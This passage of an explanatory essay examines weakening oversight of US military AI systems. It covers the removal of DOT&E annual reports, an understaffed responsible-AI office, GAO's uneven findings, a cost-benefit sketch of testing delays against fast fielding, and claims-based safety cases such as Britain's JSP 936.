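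Outsiders can also check less. On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports, according to the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group (POGO, 2026). According to Terrill, readers now need a military access card, and a defence official said the reason was that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

The worry is reasonable for new reports, because an enemy who read that the recogniser misses tanks under netting would know to buy netting. It is a weaker reason for withdrawing old reports, which anyone could already have copied. The files were still available on the department's website on 17 August to anyone with the direct addresses, and POGO has republished them. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that the law requires a version of each annual report that needs no protection,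 and that all the removed reports were unclassified.

The loss matters for research on how test arguments fail, as well as for individual weapons. DOT&E's annual reports covered both programmes that went well and programmes that went badly, so they were a much better sample than accident inquiries, even though DOT&E did not choose its programmes at random.

### The responsible-AI office

The department also has reviewers in the Responsible AI Division of its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Officials told GAO that the division was set up to build trust in AI through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, and to reduce policy barriers. According to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, it had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026. Two months later, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's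 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished. The council through which the armed services share advice on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because staff had other priorities, including guidance on generative AI.

GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Some of the projects are similar to the recogniser, since a caption in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) mentions weapons for counter-camouflage and target recognition. *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in four of the ten cases, respondents knew of no project requirements that matched the department's responsible-AI principles, and in three they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. Ten chosen projects cannot represent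 all 378, but some answers describe practical obstacles to any review. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps could not use the responsible-AI tools on classified networks, and that the Air Force could not see enough of the data and algorithms in contractors' models. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage.

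### The case for speed

The department has good reasons to want faster fielding. Soldiers who wait three extra years for a better system face danger during those years too, and GAO reported in its 2026 assessment of weapon programmes that the department "continues to struggle to deliver technologies quickly and within budget". Hegseth said in November 2025 that the department meant to accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce risk in operations.

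The January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI. It calls for small teams that put systems in users' hands, gather feedback within days and update faster than the enemy can adapt. This is a serious answer to an enemy who changes tactics every few weeks, since a year-long review would end with evidence about the enemy's tactics from a year earlier.

A rough calculation shows when a review is worth the delay. Let *w* be the chance that the recogniser has a fatal flaw, *f* the chance that the review finds it, and *d* the length of the review in months. Let *L* be the harm from fielding a flawed recogniser, measured in months of benefit from a good one. The review is worthwhile if

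*w* × *f* × *L* > *d*.

With *w* at 20% and *f* at 60%, a two-month review is worth the delay if fielding a flawed system would do enough harm to outweigh about 17 months of benefit. For a one-week review of records, the threshold is about two months of benefit. Strikes on a few buses, or one undetected armoured column, could easily do more harm than that. The threshold is higher if flaws are rarer or reviewers are worse at finding them, so it would help to know how good reviewers are.

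Crews see false marks but seldom learn of a missed tank, so feedback from use within days would mostly leave the more dangerous kind of error uncorrected. Frequent updates also use up test scenes, since each new version needs a fresh set, and the strategy calls for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release.

The strategy's Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, seems able to waive much of the AI testing manual. The clause on its powers does not mention testing, but the same paragraph lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering sets up the board. GAO reports that the same official has also overseen the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office since August 2025. So the responsible-AI staff who might object to a waiver work under the official whose board may be able to grant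 it.

Speed and testing need not conflict as much as this suggests. In December 2025 GAO recommended changes to test policy that would involve testers earlier and make testing quicker and more iterative. GAO reported that the department accepted seven of the 13 recommendations in full and five in part, and rejected one. According to Senator Warren's office, none had been carried out by August 2026.

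### Requiring an argument

American test policy calls for plans, data and reports, but not for a single account of how the results justify fielding the system. Kapusta and colleagues, in their framework for AI-enabled defence systems, propose that programmes provide one by stating claims and backing each with evidence, whichever acquisition route they use. Writing the argument down lets a reviewer challenge assumptions that might otherwise go unstated, such as the assumption that attacks will be rare.

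Britain already requires written safety cases for military aircraft. In November 2024 its Ministry of Defence also published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a directive that turns the ministry's ethical principles for AI into duties for projects. Named senior officers must ensure that their organisations follow it. A British version of the recogniser would therefore need both an aircraft safety case and evidence that the AI is dependable, and an identifiable person would be accountable for that evidence.

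A claims-based framework makes it harder for a premise to stay hidden, but requiring one does not ensure that anyone reviews the argument carefully. The Nimrod had a compulsory safety case, and its independent adviser approved the work without reading the reports. An American programme could adopt the framework and still not get a careful review, since DOT&E has 45 people and 173 programmes on its list.
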